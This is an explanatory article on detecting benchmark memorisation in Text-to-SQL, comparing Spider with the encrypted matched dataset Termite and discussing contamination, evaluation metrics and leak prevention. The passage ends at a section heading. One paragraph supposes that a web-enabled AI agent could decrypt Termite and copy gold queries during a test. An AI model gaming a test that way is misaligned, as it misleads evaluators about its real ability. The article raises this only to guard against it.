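# Measuring benchmark memorisation with structurally equivalent, unseen datasets

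## Text-to-SQL, the Spider benchmark and the kinds of memorisation

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers. Most benchmarks are public, and language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, so a model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A high score could mean that the model can do the task or that the test was in its training data. Companies rarely publish the training data for their commercial models, so outsiders usually cannot check.

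One indirect check for memorisation is to compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark with its accuracy on a *matched dataset*, which has the same structure and difficulty but entirely new content and is kept off the web. The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy on the benchmark minus the accuracy on the matched dataset, and a large gap suggests memorisation. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. It compared Spider, a well-known public benchmark, with Termite, a dataset created for the study.

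### One database and one question

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, but few people can write it. Text-to-SQL lets everyone else get information out of a database, as Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022) explain in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*. The model receives a question and the database's *schema* (its tables, columns and the links between them), and writes an SQL query. The database software runs the query and returns the answer.

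A small Spider database, concert_singer, shows the parts. It has four tables:

| Table | One row stands for | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| stadium | a stadium | Stadium_ID, Location, Name, Capacity, Highest, Lowest, Average |
| singer | a singer | Singer_ID, Name, Country, Song_Name, Song_release_year, Age, Is_male |
| concert | a concert | concert_ID, concert_Name, Theme, Stadium_ID, Year |
| singer_in_concert | one singer's appearance at one concert | concert_ID, Singer_ID |

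A *foreign key* is a declared link from a column in one table to a column in another. Stadium_ID in the concert table is a foreign key to Stadium_ID in the stadium table, which shows how to join the two tables to find out where each concert took place. The database's other two foreign keys are both in singer_in_concert, one linking to singer and the other to concert.

One of Spider's questions about this database, which *STaR-SQL* (2025) reprints as a case study, is "Show the stadium names without any concert." The reference answer, or *gold query*, is:

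```
SELECT name FROM stadium
WHERE stadium_id NOT IN (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert)
```

The part in brackets lists the ID of every stadium that has hosted a concert. The rest returns the name of every stadium in the stadium table whose ID is not on that list. To write this query, a model has to match the words of the question to two tables, use Stadium_ID to connect them, and translate "without any" into an exclusion.

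The schema alone is sometimes not enough, because it does not show how values are written in the tables. *ACT-SQL* (2023) gives an example from another Spider database, a question about singers who are not French citizens. Given only the schema, GPT-3.5 filtered on the value "French". When the prompt also included three rows from each table, the model filtered on "France", the value used in the column.

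### Spider

For *Spider* (2018), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Yale had eleven students write 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries for 200 databases, which took about 1,000 hours. The databases cover 138 subject areas, from colleges to television shows. About 70 came from college courses, tutorial websites, online data files and textbooks, and about 40 from an online library of database designs. The group assembled the other 90 from Wikipedia tables in WikiSQL, an older dataset. Much of Spider's raw material was therefore on the web before Spider existed.

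Under the writing rules, the students avoided vague questions and questions that need outside knowledge, and they spelled out abbreviated column names. When several queries would answer a question equally well, they all chose the same query pattern. Yu and colleagues wanted this consistency because conflicting answers to similar questions make training harder, but it also gives Spider regular patterns that a model can learn.

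Spider's main contribution was to use different databases for training and testing. Yu and colleagues added the databases of six older datasets and put 146 databases in the training split, 20 in the validation split and 40 in the test split, keeping all questions about a database in the same split. They also tried splitting the questions at random, so that the same database could appear in both training and test. TypeSQL, one of the better systems of the time, matched the gold query on 33.0% of test questions under the random split but only 8.2% under the database split, so much of what it had learned was evidently about particular databases.

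Ranaldi and colleagues used only the validation split, which has 20 databases, including concert_singer, and 1,035 question-query pairs by their count (1,034 by Yu and colleagues' count). This split is public, and papers print its questions next to the answers, as STaR-SQL does with the stadium question.

Each Spider question has a difficulty grade of easy, medium, hard or extra-hard. The grade depends only on the gold query and rises with the number of SQL operations, selected columns and conditions. The concert_singer database has questions at all four levels. The table below shortens the last question and describes its long gold query in words.

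| Hardness level | Question | Gold query |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | How many singers do we have? | `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` |
| Medium | How many singers are from each country? | `SELECT country, count(*) FROM singer GROUP BY country` |
| Hard | Show the stadium names without any concert. | `SELECT name FROM stadium WHERE stadium_id NOT IN (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert)` |
| Extra-hard | Name and capacity of the stadium with the most concerts since 2014 | Joins the concert and stadium tables, keeps concerts from 2014 onwards, counts them for each stadium, sorts the stadiums by that count and returns the top one's name and capacity |

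Ranaldi and colleagues summarise the levels differently. In their account easy queries use one table, while medium and hard queries span several. Spider's labels do not follow that rule. The medium query above uses only the singer table, and so does a hard one that lists songs by singers older than the average. Anyone who matched a new dataset to Spider by counting tables would get the wrong mix of difficulty. (They report grading their own queries by Spider's definition, so the slip may be only in the description.)

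BIRD, a Text-to-SQL benchmark from 2023, also tests models on databases absent from its training split. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) cites it for its messy values and its need for outside knowledge. Ranaldi and colleagues point out that BIRD, like Spider, was built from public resources, so a model may already have seen its content despite its later date.

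### Deciding whether a query is right

Two queries can look different and mean the same thing, so comparing the text of a model's query with the gold query rejects some correct answers. *Execution accuracy* avoids this by measuring the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query on one database.

Execution accuracy can reward a wrong query that returns the right result by luck. Suppose a model has to count the concerts held in 2014 or 2015. If it ignores the years and counts every row of the concert table, its query is wrong, but it still gets the point if the table happens to contain only concerts from those two years. The problem is worse when the correct query returns nothing, because any wrong query that also returns nothing will pass. Somov and Tutubalina preferred a cleaned version of Spider partly because it has 231 queries with empty results,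 compared with 1,665 in the original.

Ideally, a query would count as correct exactly when it is *equivalent* to the gold query, meaning that the two return the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries. Any sentence of first-order logic about the contents of some tables can be turned into an SQL query that returns a row if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything exactly when no finite database makes the sentence true. A general equivalence checker could therefore decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is true in some finite structure, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can do that. Automatic provers exist for restricted kinds of query, but they do not support operations that Text-to-SQL needs, such as sorting.

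A single database on which two queries return different results proves that they are not equivalent. *Test suite accuracy* searches for such databases systematically. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, start from the gold query and make small changes to it, one at a time: a different number, a different comparison sign, a missing condition. This gives about 94 "neighbour" queries for each gold query in Spider, most of them wrong in some subtle way. They then generate 1,000 random databases per schema. These respect the foreign keys (in concert_singer, the stadium table has to be filled before the concert table, because every concert needs an existing stadium) and include some values from the gold query and values close to them. They add a random database to the suite only if it distinguishes the gold query from a neighbour that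 no database already in the suite distinguishes from it. The suites average 42 databases per query, and a model's query must return the same result as the gold query on all of them.

Spider's original databases fail to expose 5% of the neighbours, compared with less than 1% for the test suites. Zhong and colleagues rescored 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard and found that scoring on a single database had overstated their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. The error rose from 3.6 points on easy questions to 11.0 on extra-hard ones. Later systems show a similar difference. ACT-SQL with GPT-4, for example, reached 82.9% execution accuracy on the validation split and 74.5% test suite accuracy.

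Eight points is a large amount when measuring a difference between two scores. Using execution accuracy on both datasets does not fully solve the problem either, because if the benchmark's tables are sparser than the matched dataset's, more wrong queries will pass on the benchmark, creating a gap unrelated to memorisation.

### What a model can remember

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. For example, a web crawl might pick up the *database dump* of concert_singer, a text file of SQL commands that recreate the database's structure (CREATE TABLE) and rows (INSERT). A model trained on that crawl is contaminated with respect to concert_singer, even if the file changes none of the model's answers. Memorisation is one possible effect of contamination.

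*Verbatim memorisation* means reproducing a specific item from the benchmark. The clearest examples involve odd items. One concert_singer question is "What is the maximum capacity and the average of all stadiums?", and its gold query is `select max(capacity), average from stadium`. This query selects the column named Average, which contains attendance figures. Most readers would take the question to be about average capacity, and the gold query for Spider's rewording of it does compute `avg(capacity)`. A model that returned exactly the odd query would probably be recalling it, although it could also have chosen the column because its name matches the word "average" in the question.

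*Pattern-level memorisation* means reusing a query template or a question form from the benchmark with new names filled in. The stadium query has the template "names from A whose ID is not in B". A model asked "Which singers have never appeared in a concert?" can answer correctly by replacing A with singer and B with singer_in_concert, even if it has never seen this question or this query.

*Generalisation* means producing a correct query that no stored item or template supplies. "Which stadiums without any concert are larger than average?" needs the exclusion from the stadium query together with a comparison against an average, which concert_singer uses elsewhere for singers' ages:

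```sql
SELECT name FROM stadium
WHERE capacity > (SELECT avg(capacity) FROM stadium)
  AND stadium_id NOT IN (SELECT stadium_id FROM concert)
```

If the training data contained both halves but never together, the model had to combine them itself. Somov and Tutubalina call this compositional generalisation, and they use domain generalisation to mean adapting to new databases.

The boundary between patterns and generalisation is not sharp, and human programmers also reuse templates. Whether pattern-level memorisation makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used to predict. If users will ask the same forms of question about other databases, knowing the templates is a real ability. The score is misleading when someone reads it as evidence that the model can handle forms it has not seen.

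### An earlier version of the problem

Text-to-SQL researchers encountered pattern-level memorisation before large language models existed. Each early dataset had a single database and many rewordings of the same questions. Deng and colleagues write that models could do decently on these datasets simply by memorising SQL patterns.

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, measured how much this mattered. The usual *question split* puts each question-query pair in either training or test. But "what states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" need the same query with a different name in it, so many test queries differed from training queries only in such details. They proposed a *query split*, which replaces every name and number in the queries with a variable, groups the queries that are then identical, and randomly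 assigns each group, with all its questions, to training, development or test.

They also wrote a deliberately limited baseline, which picks a template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It cannot produce a new query form, so it must score zero on the query split. The table compares the baseline with their strongest neural model on these datasets, one that could copy words from the question into its output. ATIS contains questions about flights, and Scholar contains questions about academic publications.

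| Dataset | System | Question split | Query split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Neural model with copying | 51% | 32% |
| ATIS | Template baseline | 46% | 0% |
| Scholar | Neural model with copying | 59% | 5% |
| Scholar | Template baseline | 52% | 0% |

The neural model lost 19 points on ATIS and 54 on Scholar. Some of that loss could come from a difference in difficulty, because the two splits have different test questions and nobody checked that they were equally hard. The baseline is better evidence, because it couldn't compose anything and still came within 5 to 7 points of the neural model on the usual split. A respectable score there therefore required little more than choosing a template and filling it in. The neural model's mistakes also fit this explanation, as 94 of its 298 wrong answers on Scholar's query split matched the query for another question in the dataset, apart from the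 names.

Spider, from the same year, went further by withholding whole databases from training. Yu and colleagues expected that models would then succeed only by understanding the questions. That was reasonable when researchers chose all of a model's training data. But a large language model has already been trained on much of the web, and splitting a dataset does not remove anything the model has already seen.

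Somov and Tutubalina tested a GPT-4 system on several splits of the cleaned Spider, measuring execution accuracy. It scored 86% when the test queries had new templates, 76.5% when the databases were new, and 66.4% when the test queries were longer than the training ones. T5-large, a much smaller model that they trained on the task themselves, scored 69%, 63.4% and 24.3%. The GPT-4 system relies on worked examples in its prompt, so the split controls only which examples are available there. The "new" templates and databases may still have been in GPT-4's training data. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4 did better because it had seen them before or because it is much better at composing queries.

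### From a lower score to memory

A matched dataset replaces the withheld part of an old benchmark with material written from scratch. It has the benchmark's structure but none of its content, so a model that relies on skill alone should do equally well on both. If the model does worse on the new dataset, the difference is due to its memory of the old content.

The gap between a model's scores on Spider and on the matched dataset mainly reflects verbatim memorisation of particular queries, schemas and column names. Because the matched dataset copies Spider's structure, a template learned from Spider works on it too, so pattern-level memorisation raises both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. A model with no gap could therefore still depend heavily on Spider's patterns.

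The inference rests on three assumptions. One is that the new dataset is unseen. If it has leaked into the training data, the model may have memorised it too, and the gap will shrink or vanish even though the benchmark score is inflated.

Another assumption is that the two datasets are equally hard. A harder new dataset produces an accuracy gap without any memorisation, and an easier one can hide real memorisation. This is probably the most difficult assumption to check, because the obvious measure of a dataset's difficulty for a model is the model's accuracy, which is what is in dispute.

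The last is that the difference exceeds chance. Suppose a model's long-run accuracy is 70% on both datasets, and the benchmark has 1,035 questions while the matched dataset has 200. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 7 points, in either direction, one time in twenty. The real margin is wider because the questions are not independent. Most of the gold queries in concert_singer serve two wordings of the same question, and a model that misreads a schema is likely to fail on several questions about it.

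## Building a dataset with Spider's structure and new content

Ranaldi and colleagues wrote Termite as a matched dataset for comparison with Spider's validation split. It has ten databases and 202 question-query pairs. The name stands for "Text-to-SQL Repository Made Invisible to Engines", and the group distributes the dataset encrypted so that search engines cannot index its contents.

### Writing the databases and questions

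Ranaldi and colleagues made the databases by hand and avoided public sources such as Wikipedia and the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. Most have Italian names, such as farmacia (pharmacy), galleria (gallery), recensioni (reviews) and voli (flights). Others are called bowling, hackathon and coronavirus.

Part of this content is a thorough reworking of databases that students at the University of Rome Tor Vergata had designed, as Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues explain in *Termite Italian Text-to-SQL* (2024). The domains are not all new either. The voli database covers flights, as does flight_2 in Spider's validation split. A model that remembers flight_2 might do slightly better on voli, which would make the accuracy gap slightly too small.

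For each database, the group wrote about five questions at each of Spider's four hardness levels, with a gold query for each question. The totals range from 17 questions for voli to 24 for bowling. They graded the queries by Spider's definition of hardness and followed its question style. The questions are direct, unambiguous and colloquial, and a reader can answer them from the schema without outside knowledge. If the pharmacy questions required knowledge of how Italian prescriptions work, a model could fail them for a reason unrelated to memorisation or SQL.

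Spider's questions are not spread evenly over the hardness levels. Of the 45 questions about concert_singer, four are easy, 24 medium, 13 hard and four extra-hard. Suppose a model has memorised neither dataset and gets 90% of easy questions right, 75% of medium, 50% of hard and 30% of extra-hard. It would average 65% on concert_singer's mix and 61% on an even mix like Termite's, a four-point gap due entirely to the proportions. Anyone comparing the two datasets therefore has to compare them one hardness level at a time, as Ranaldi and colleagues do.

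### How closely the statistics match

| Property | Spider (validation split) | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Question-query pairs | 1,035 | 202 |
| Pairs per database | 51.75 | 20.2 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.46 | 5.56 |
| Foreign keys as a share of columns | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Compound names as a share of columns | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Abbreviated names as a share of columns | 0.10 | 0.12 |

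The number of questions affects how precisely a score measures ability, and the number of databases affects how much one unusual schema can change the score. The other properties could make the questions harder or easier.

More tables give a model more places to look for what the question mentions and more possible joins, and more columns per table give it more wrong columns to choose from. Termite is very close to Spider on both measures. The difference in foreign keys is harder to interpret. A typical database in either dataset has 22 or 23 columns, so the shares in the table come to between three and four foreign keys per database in Spider and about three in Termite. Termite's tables could have fewer connections, which would leave fewer joins to get wrong, or some connections could be undeclared, in which case the model has to guess them.

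Column names matter because the model has to connect them with the words of the question. In an example about carcinogenic molecules from *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026), the model filtered on the wrong value of a column called label in a table called molecule. It wrote the correct query after the table was renamed to Chem_Molecules and the column to carcinogenic_flag. Both new names are compound names, and they carry more information than the single words they replaced. If compound names are generally more informative, Termite's lower share of them makes it a little harder than Spider and inflates the performance gap between the two.

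Abbreviations have the opposite effect because they remove information. *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026), a benchmark for locating the parts of a schema that a question needs, identifies them as a major source of difficulty. In its column-search task, 71% of the needed columns had abbreviations or codes for names, such as "mtbfh". The effect is probably smaller in Termite, where the model sees a whole schema of about 22 columns instead of searching a large collection. The difference between 10% and 12% is also tiny.

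Individual databases differ from these averages. Four of Spider's 20 databases have compound names for more than 85% of their columns, whereas no Termite database exceeds 65%. Five of Termite's ten databases have no abbreviations, while voli has them in 43% of its columns. A model that struggles with abbreviations would lose points mainly in two or three databases.

The table above also omits how a designer divides information between database tables, so two datasets could match on every row and still differ in this respect. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) isolates this factor by asking a model the same question about several schemas that hold the same data, then checking whether its answers agree. Ranaldi and colleagues accept that simple statistics cannot settle how hard a dataset is, and they also had people who know SQL attempt samples from both datasets.

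### A counterpart to concert_singer

The following database is an illustration and is not part of Termite. It has the same structure of tables and links as concert_singer but describes a pottery workshop, where potters take part in firings and each firing happens in one kiln.

| Table in concert_singer | Counterpart | Columns of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| stadium | kiln | Kiln_ID, Village, Name, Volume, Hottest, Coldest, Average |
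| singer | potter | Potter_ID, Name, Region, Glaze_Name, Glaze_first_year, Age, Is_apprentice |
| concert | firing | firing_ID, firing_Name, Fuel, Kiln_ID, Year |
| singer_in_concert | potter_in_firing | firing_ID, Potter_ID |

Both databases have 21 columns, ten of them with compound names, and three foreign keys that link the tables in the same way. The questions carry over too:

| Hardness level | Question | Gold query |
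|---|---|---|
| Easy | How many potters do we have? | `SELECT count(*) FROM potter` |
| Medium | How many potters are from each region? | `SELECT region, count(*) FROM potter GROUP BY region` |
| Hard | Show the kiln names without any firing. | `SELECT name FROM kiln WHERE kiln_id NOT IN (SELECT kiln_id FROM firing)` |
| Extra-hard | Name and volume of the kiln with the most firings since 2014 | `SELECT kiln.name, kiln.volume FROM firing JOIN kiln ON firing.kiln_id = kiln.kiln_id WHERE firing.year >= 2014 GROUP BY kiln.kiln_id ORDER BY count(*) DESC LIMIT 1` |

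Choosing the rows takes more thought than the nearly mechanical steps so far. At least one kiln must have no firings, or the hard question will have an empty result, which wrong queries can match by chance. Matching the question's wording to the stored values should also be about as hard as it is in Spider. For example, one concert_singer question asks about "French singers" when the table contains "France", so a fair counterpart would ask about "Tuscan potters" and store "Tuscany".

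Copying Spider's mistakes into the new dataset helps keep the two equally hard. For example, Spider asks for "the maximum capacity and the average of all stadiums", and its gold query selects the attendance column named Average. A faithful counterpart would ask for "the maximum volume and the average of all kilns" and select the column of average temperatures. A model with no memory of Spider would often fail both questions. Correcting the mistake would make the new dataset easier and hide some memorisation. Ranaldi and colleagues set out to write unambiguous questions, so if Termite is cleaner than Spider, this difference by itself would make the gap they measured between the two too small.

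Even a careful counterpart can't match how familiar Spider's topics are. People write about singers and concerts far more than about kilns, and "firing" has a more common meaning outside pottery. A model could therefore do worse on the pottery database even if it remembered nothing from Spider. Spreading the new content over many domains helps, since some will be more familiar than Spider's and others less.

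### Matching averages or matching questions

The pottery database has a *twin* for each Spider question it copies. Ranaldi and colleagues matched Termite to Spider in overall statistics and hardness levels, but no Termite question corresponds to a particular Spider question.

Twins allow a more precise comparison. Suppose a model attempts 200 Spider questions and their 200 twins, with these results:

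| | Twin right | Twin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Spider question right** | 110 | 30 |
| **Spider question wrong** | 10 | 50 |

The model scores 70% on Spider and 60% on the twins. Only the pairs with different results contribute to the accuracy gap. If *b* is the number of pairs where the model gets only the Spider question right, *c* the number where it gets only the twin right, and *n* the number of pairs, then:

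```
gap            = (b - c) / n                          = 10 points
standard error = sqrt(b + c - (b - c)^2 / n) / n      = 3.1 points
```

The 95% margin is about 6 points either way. Two unrelated sets of 200 questions with the same scores would have a margin of about 9 points, because one set might contain more questions that this model finds hard. If Spider and the twins were equally hard and memory played no role, each of the 40 pairs with different results would be equally likely to favour Spider or the twin, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which isn't quite true of questions about the same database. Researchers can also read the 30 questions that the model answered correctly only in their Spider form and look for signs of recall, such as an odd gold query.

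Item twins already exist in Text-to-SQL. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which studies a Text-to-SQL model that hands some questions to a slower agent, used another model to rename every table and column in eight databases. The old and new names could not share any word of three or more letters. The study then rewrote the gold queries with an SQL parser and confirmed that all 177 still returned the original results. It also reworded the questions but kept all their values.

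This check works only because the data stay the same, but that also weakens the test for memorisation, since a model could recognise a familiar database from its values even when the columns are renamed. The pottery database replaces the values as well, so its gold queries can't be checked against the old results and someone has to verify each one by hand. That extra work is one reason to match only Spider's averages, as Termite does.

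### Which memories the gap can detect

Templates learned from Spider still work on a matched dataset, as the pottery database shows:

| What a model might remember from Spider | Helps on concert_singer | Helps on the pottery database |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query for a particular question | Yes | No |
| The names of the columns in stadium | Yes | No |
| The country column contains "France" | Yes | No |
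| "X without any Y" becomes `NOT IN` | Yes | Yes |
| "The most" becomes `ORDER BY count(*) DESC LIMIT 1` | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows are verbatim memorisation and the last two are pattern-level memorisation.

Termite is less clear-cut than the pottery database. It matches Spider's hardness levels, but each level contains many templates. Simple forms, such as counting the rows of a table, surely appear in both datasets. The extra-hard queries may overlap much less, and Ranaldi and colleagues don't report how many templates the datasets share. A model that relies on Spider's templates will lose points where Termite needs a form that Spider lacks, so the gap between its Spider and Termite scores could partly reflect pattern-level memorisation.

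*DatalogBench* (2026) has the same limit in a related task, turning text into Datalog, a logic-based query language. It renames the relations (Datalog's equivalent of tables) and uses newly generated input data, but acknowledges that its contamination scan cannot rule out a model recalling a program's structure under the new names. It also argues that a benchmark shouldn't penalise this recall for standard constructions, such as finding everything reachable from a starting point, because knowing how such programs are structured is ordinary competence.

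That view is reasonable for standard constructions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model handles unusual requests. A dataset designed to test patterns would need new query forms as well as new content. In effect, it would combine Spider's database split with the query split of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues.

One could strip the names and values from all of Spider's gold queries, list the remaining templates, and write questions whose queries match none of them. For the pottery database, a candidate would be "Which potters have taken part in firings at every kiln?"

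```sql
SELECT name FROM potter
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM kiln WHERE kiln_id NOT IN (
    SELECT firing.kiln_id
    FROM firing JOIN potter_in_firing
      ON firing.firing_id = potter_in_firing.firing_id
    WHERE potter_in_firing.potter_id = potter.potter_id))
```

The query selects potters with no kiln missing from their records. No concert_singer query has this form, but a builder would also have to check the rest of Spider for it.

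The design then has three scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on Spider, 72% on new databases with Spider's templates, and 55% on new databases with new templates. The first drop, of 8 points, estimates the benefit of remembering Spider's content. The second, of 17 points, reflects both reliance on Spider's templates and any extra difficulty of the new ones. That extra difficulty is hard to remove because Spider's top difficulty level has no upper limit. The query about every kiln, for example, is harder for anyone than most of Spider's extra-hard queries. Templates absent from Spider may also be common in the rest of the training data, so the design measures dependence on Spider's templates, not on memorised templates in general.

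*DatalogBench* contains an easier comparison that needs no new query forms. For 27 of its tasks, no Datalog solution had ever been public, while the other 109 come from sources that had published Datalog. A model that relies on recalling Datalog text should do relatively worse on the 27. *DatalogBench* treats this only as the closest thing it has to a control, because the underlying logic was public in both cases.

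### Italian Termite

Ranaldi and colleagues presented Termite again in 2024 as an Italian benchmark, in the paper that mentions the students' databases. They describe its databases and questions as conceived in Italian, unlike earlier benchmarks that translate Spider. The bowling database has tables called pista (lane) and giocatori (players), and one question is "Conta il numero di giocatori per partita" (count the number of players per game). GPT-3.5's reported execution accuracy ranged from 20% on recensioni to 69% on galleria and averaged 50% across the ten databases.

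Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, later ran four open-weight models from 2024 on the same questions:

| Model | Training | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Multilingual | 45.6% |
| ANITA 8B | A smaller Llama model, tuned on instructions translated into Italian | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multilingual, tuned on English instructions | 36.1% |
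| Minerva 7B | Trained from scratch on equal parts Italian and English | 4.0% |

Apart from Minerva, the models mostly wrote valid SQL that returned the wrong result. Scores on individual databases varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B got 26% on galleria, where GPT-3.5 did best, and 50% on recensioni, where GPT-3.5 did worst. Each database has only about 20 questions, so much of this variation may be chance. Neither paper gives Spider scores, so neither provides an accuracy gap.

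The GPT-3.5 figures raise a problem for the original contamination study, which never states the language of Termite's questions. For all ten databases, the score in the Italian paper equals, to within rounding, the unweighted average of the four hardness-level scores in the contamination study. For the bowling database, those scores are 100%, 55.55%, 33.33% and 14.28%, which average 50.79%, the figure in the Italian paper. Both papers almost certainly report the same run of GPT-3.5, although the earlier one calls the measure test suite accuracy and the later one calls it execution accuracy. The two papers also give identical dataset statistics, including the shares of compound and abbreviated column names.

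The simplest explanation is that Termite has only ever existed in Italian. If so, GPT-3.5 received English questions from Spider and Italian questions from Termite, which could explain some of its lower accuracy on Termite. An English version with the same statistics is possible, but then the figures in the Italian paper would not be results for Italian questions.

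## Keeping the new dataset out of training data

A matched dataset has to be unseen, and a recent release date does not guarantee that. As Ranaldi and colleagues note of BIRD, a dataset released after a model's *training cutoff* (the date after which nothing was added to its training data) can still consist of old public material.

Suppose someone downloads a table of Olympic medallists from Kaggle in 2026 and writes new questions about it. The questions can't be in the training data of a model trained in 2024, but the table may well be, along with other people's code for querying it. That would make it easier for the model to get details right, such as whether the country column contains "France" or "FRA". Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this advantage, so Ranaldi and colleagues extend the warning to hidden test sets.

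Termite may have this problem too. Students sometimes post their coursework on code-hosting sites, and Ranaldi and colleagues don't report whether any of the student databases behind Termite were posted online. The researchers reworked the databases thoroughly, so any effect is probably small.

### An encrypted file and a printed password

Even new material doesn't stay unseen for long once it is public, because people copy it. *Spider Databases (SQLite)*, an upload on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, repackages Spider's databases, questions and gold queries in one zip file. The upload is useful because the standard download on that site lacks the databases, which are needed to run the queries. But a developer who excluded Spider's official site from a training crawl could still collect this copy.

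Ranaldi and colleagues therefore distribute Termite as an encrypted file and print the password in a footnote to their paper. The password can be public because the encryption is meant to stop web crawlers, the programs that download pages and files in bulk for search engines and training collections. A crawler that downloads the file gets bytes that look random, and ordinary crawlers don't search papers for passwords. Users have one extra step, which is to decrypt the file with the password.

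Encryption does not stop anyone who wants the contents, because a person or an AI agent with web access can read the footnote. GPT-3.5 could only return text, but an agent that recognised a Termite question could find the file, decrypt it and copy the gold query during a test. That would inflate its score without any contamination. Testers can prevent this by cutting off the agent's network access.

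Encryption also has no effect on what users do with the files once they have decrypted them. Termite's licence, GPL-3.0, lets anyone redistribute it, decrypted or not. Ranaldi and colleagues want the dataset to be "permanently fresh", but a single decrypted copy in a public repository could end that. Web searches in December 2026 found no such copy, but this is weak evidence because search engines index only part of what is on code-hosting sites.

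Small pieces of Termite are already public. The Italian paper by Ranaldi and colleagues prints a question about the bowling database and GPT-3.5's answer, which names three columns of one table. More of Termite may have become public after Nissim and colleagues tested four open-weight models, since they published their evaluation code and planned to publish all the models' outputs. The outputs for Termite would be about 800 SQL queries containing many table and column names. If the files also included the prompts, they would contain the questions and schemas in plain text.

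### Sending the questions to a hosted model

Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the test to the company that runs it. With each Termite question, Ranaldi and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the whole database dump, including sample rows, so OpenAI's servers received every schema and question. The researchers didn't send the gold queries, but GPT-3.5 produced correct queries on those servers for about half of the 202 questions.

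Whether sending the questions to a company's model leads to contamination depends on the company's terms. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in. The chat version of GPT-3.5 became available through that interface on the same day, so the policy covers the Termite experiments. Pasting the questions into the consumer version of ChatGPT would be riskier, because OpenAI may train on those conversations unless the user opts out. In either case, outsiders can't verify what the company does with the data.

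Nissim and colleagues avoided this exposure by running their four models on an Italian supercomputer. That works only for models whose weights are available.

### Marker strings and filters

A *marker string* is a long random code included in every file of a benchmark. Model developers can search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. Markers take almost no effort to add and leave the dataset readable, but they work only if developers run the search, and they miss any copy that lacks the code. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark from 2022, has a marker string, but OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of the benchmark had entered the model's training data by mistake.

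Markers can also reveal a leak. Nobody can guess a long random code, so a model that completes it from the first few characters must have seen it in training, though possibly only on a web page about the marker. A marker inside Termite's encrypted file would give later testers a simple way to look for leaked copies.

Developers can also filter without markers, by searching for passages that overlap with known benchmarks. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, while looser matching by meaning can remove too much legitimate text. They add that filtering the original training data doesn't remove test material that arrives later, for example in text generated by another model that had memorised it.

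### Private test sets

An evaluator can instead keep the test set private and publish only the scores, so that outside users have no test questions to leak. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) do this in *M-GATE* for a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, releasing a few examples that are not part of the live test.

The evaluator then has to run every test, which limits how often anyone can test a model and can make testing too expensive for small open-source projects. Outsiders also can't inspect the questions, which is a particular drawback for a matched dataset because readers need to judge whether it is as hard as the original.

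Private questions still have to be given to the models being tested. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on grammar items chosen to be difficult for current models, so some models probably processed the items before the benchmark opened. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a system that can bring the model and the questions together in a secure computing environment. But companies are often unwilling to hand over a commercial model's weights, and testing through a hosted service exposes the questions again.

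### Newer data and continual renewal

Another approach is to build the test from data that did not exist at the model's training cutoff, as researchers did in 2026 for a set of 227 questions. The dataset does not need to be kept secret, provided the developer has stated the cutoff correctly and the test takes place before the next model is trained. But new data often have an old structure. A football league's 2026 results are new, but the columns for home team, away team and score may be the same as in every earlier season, so a model could have memorised the schema without having seen any of the new rows.

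Because each such dataset expires, some groups keep replacing theirs. The BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) does this for Text-to-SQL. It opened in May 2025 with 18 databases and 270 tasks, and in September the team added 600 tasks on 22 new databases. The team plans to include 50 new databases in each release, built from regularly updated data files. Neither of these releases reached that number, which suggests that renewal takes a lot of work.

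LiveSQLBench publishes its databases openly, so each release can become training material for later models. *LiveBench* (2025), a general benchmark by White and colleagues, has the same limitation because it adds questions every month and releases all of them along with the models' answers. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because a change in score may come from the questions.

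LiveSQLBench couldn't replace Termite. Its smaller databases have around 127 columns and its larger ones more than 1,340, while a typical Spider or Termite database has about 22. A lower score on LiveSQLBench than on Spider would therefore mostly reflect harder schemas rather than memorisation. To keep measuring memorisation of Spider, someone would have to match every new release to Spider.

### Publishing the model's working state

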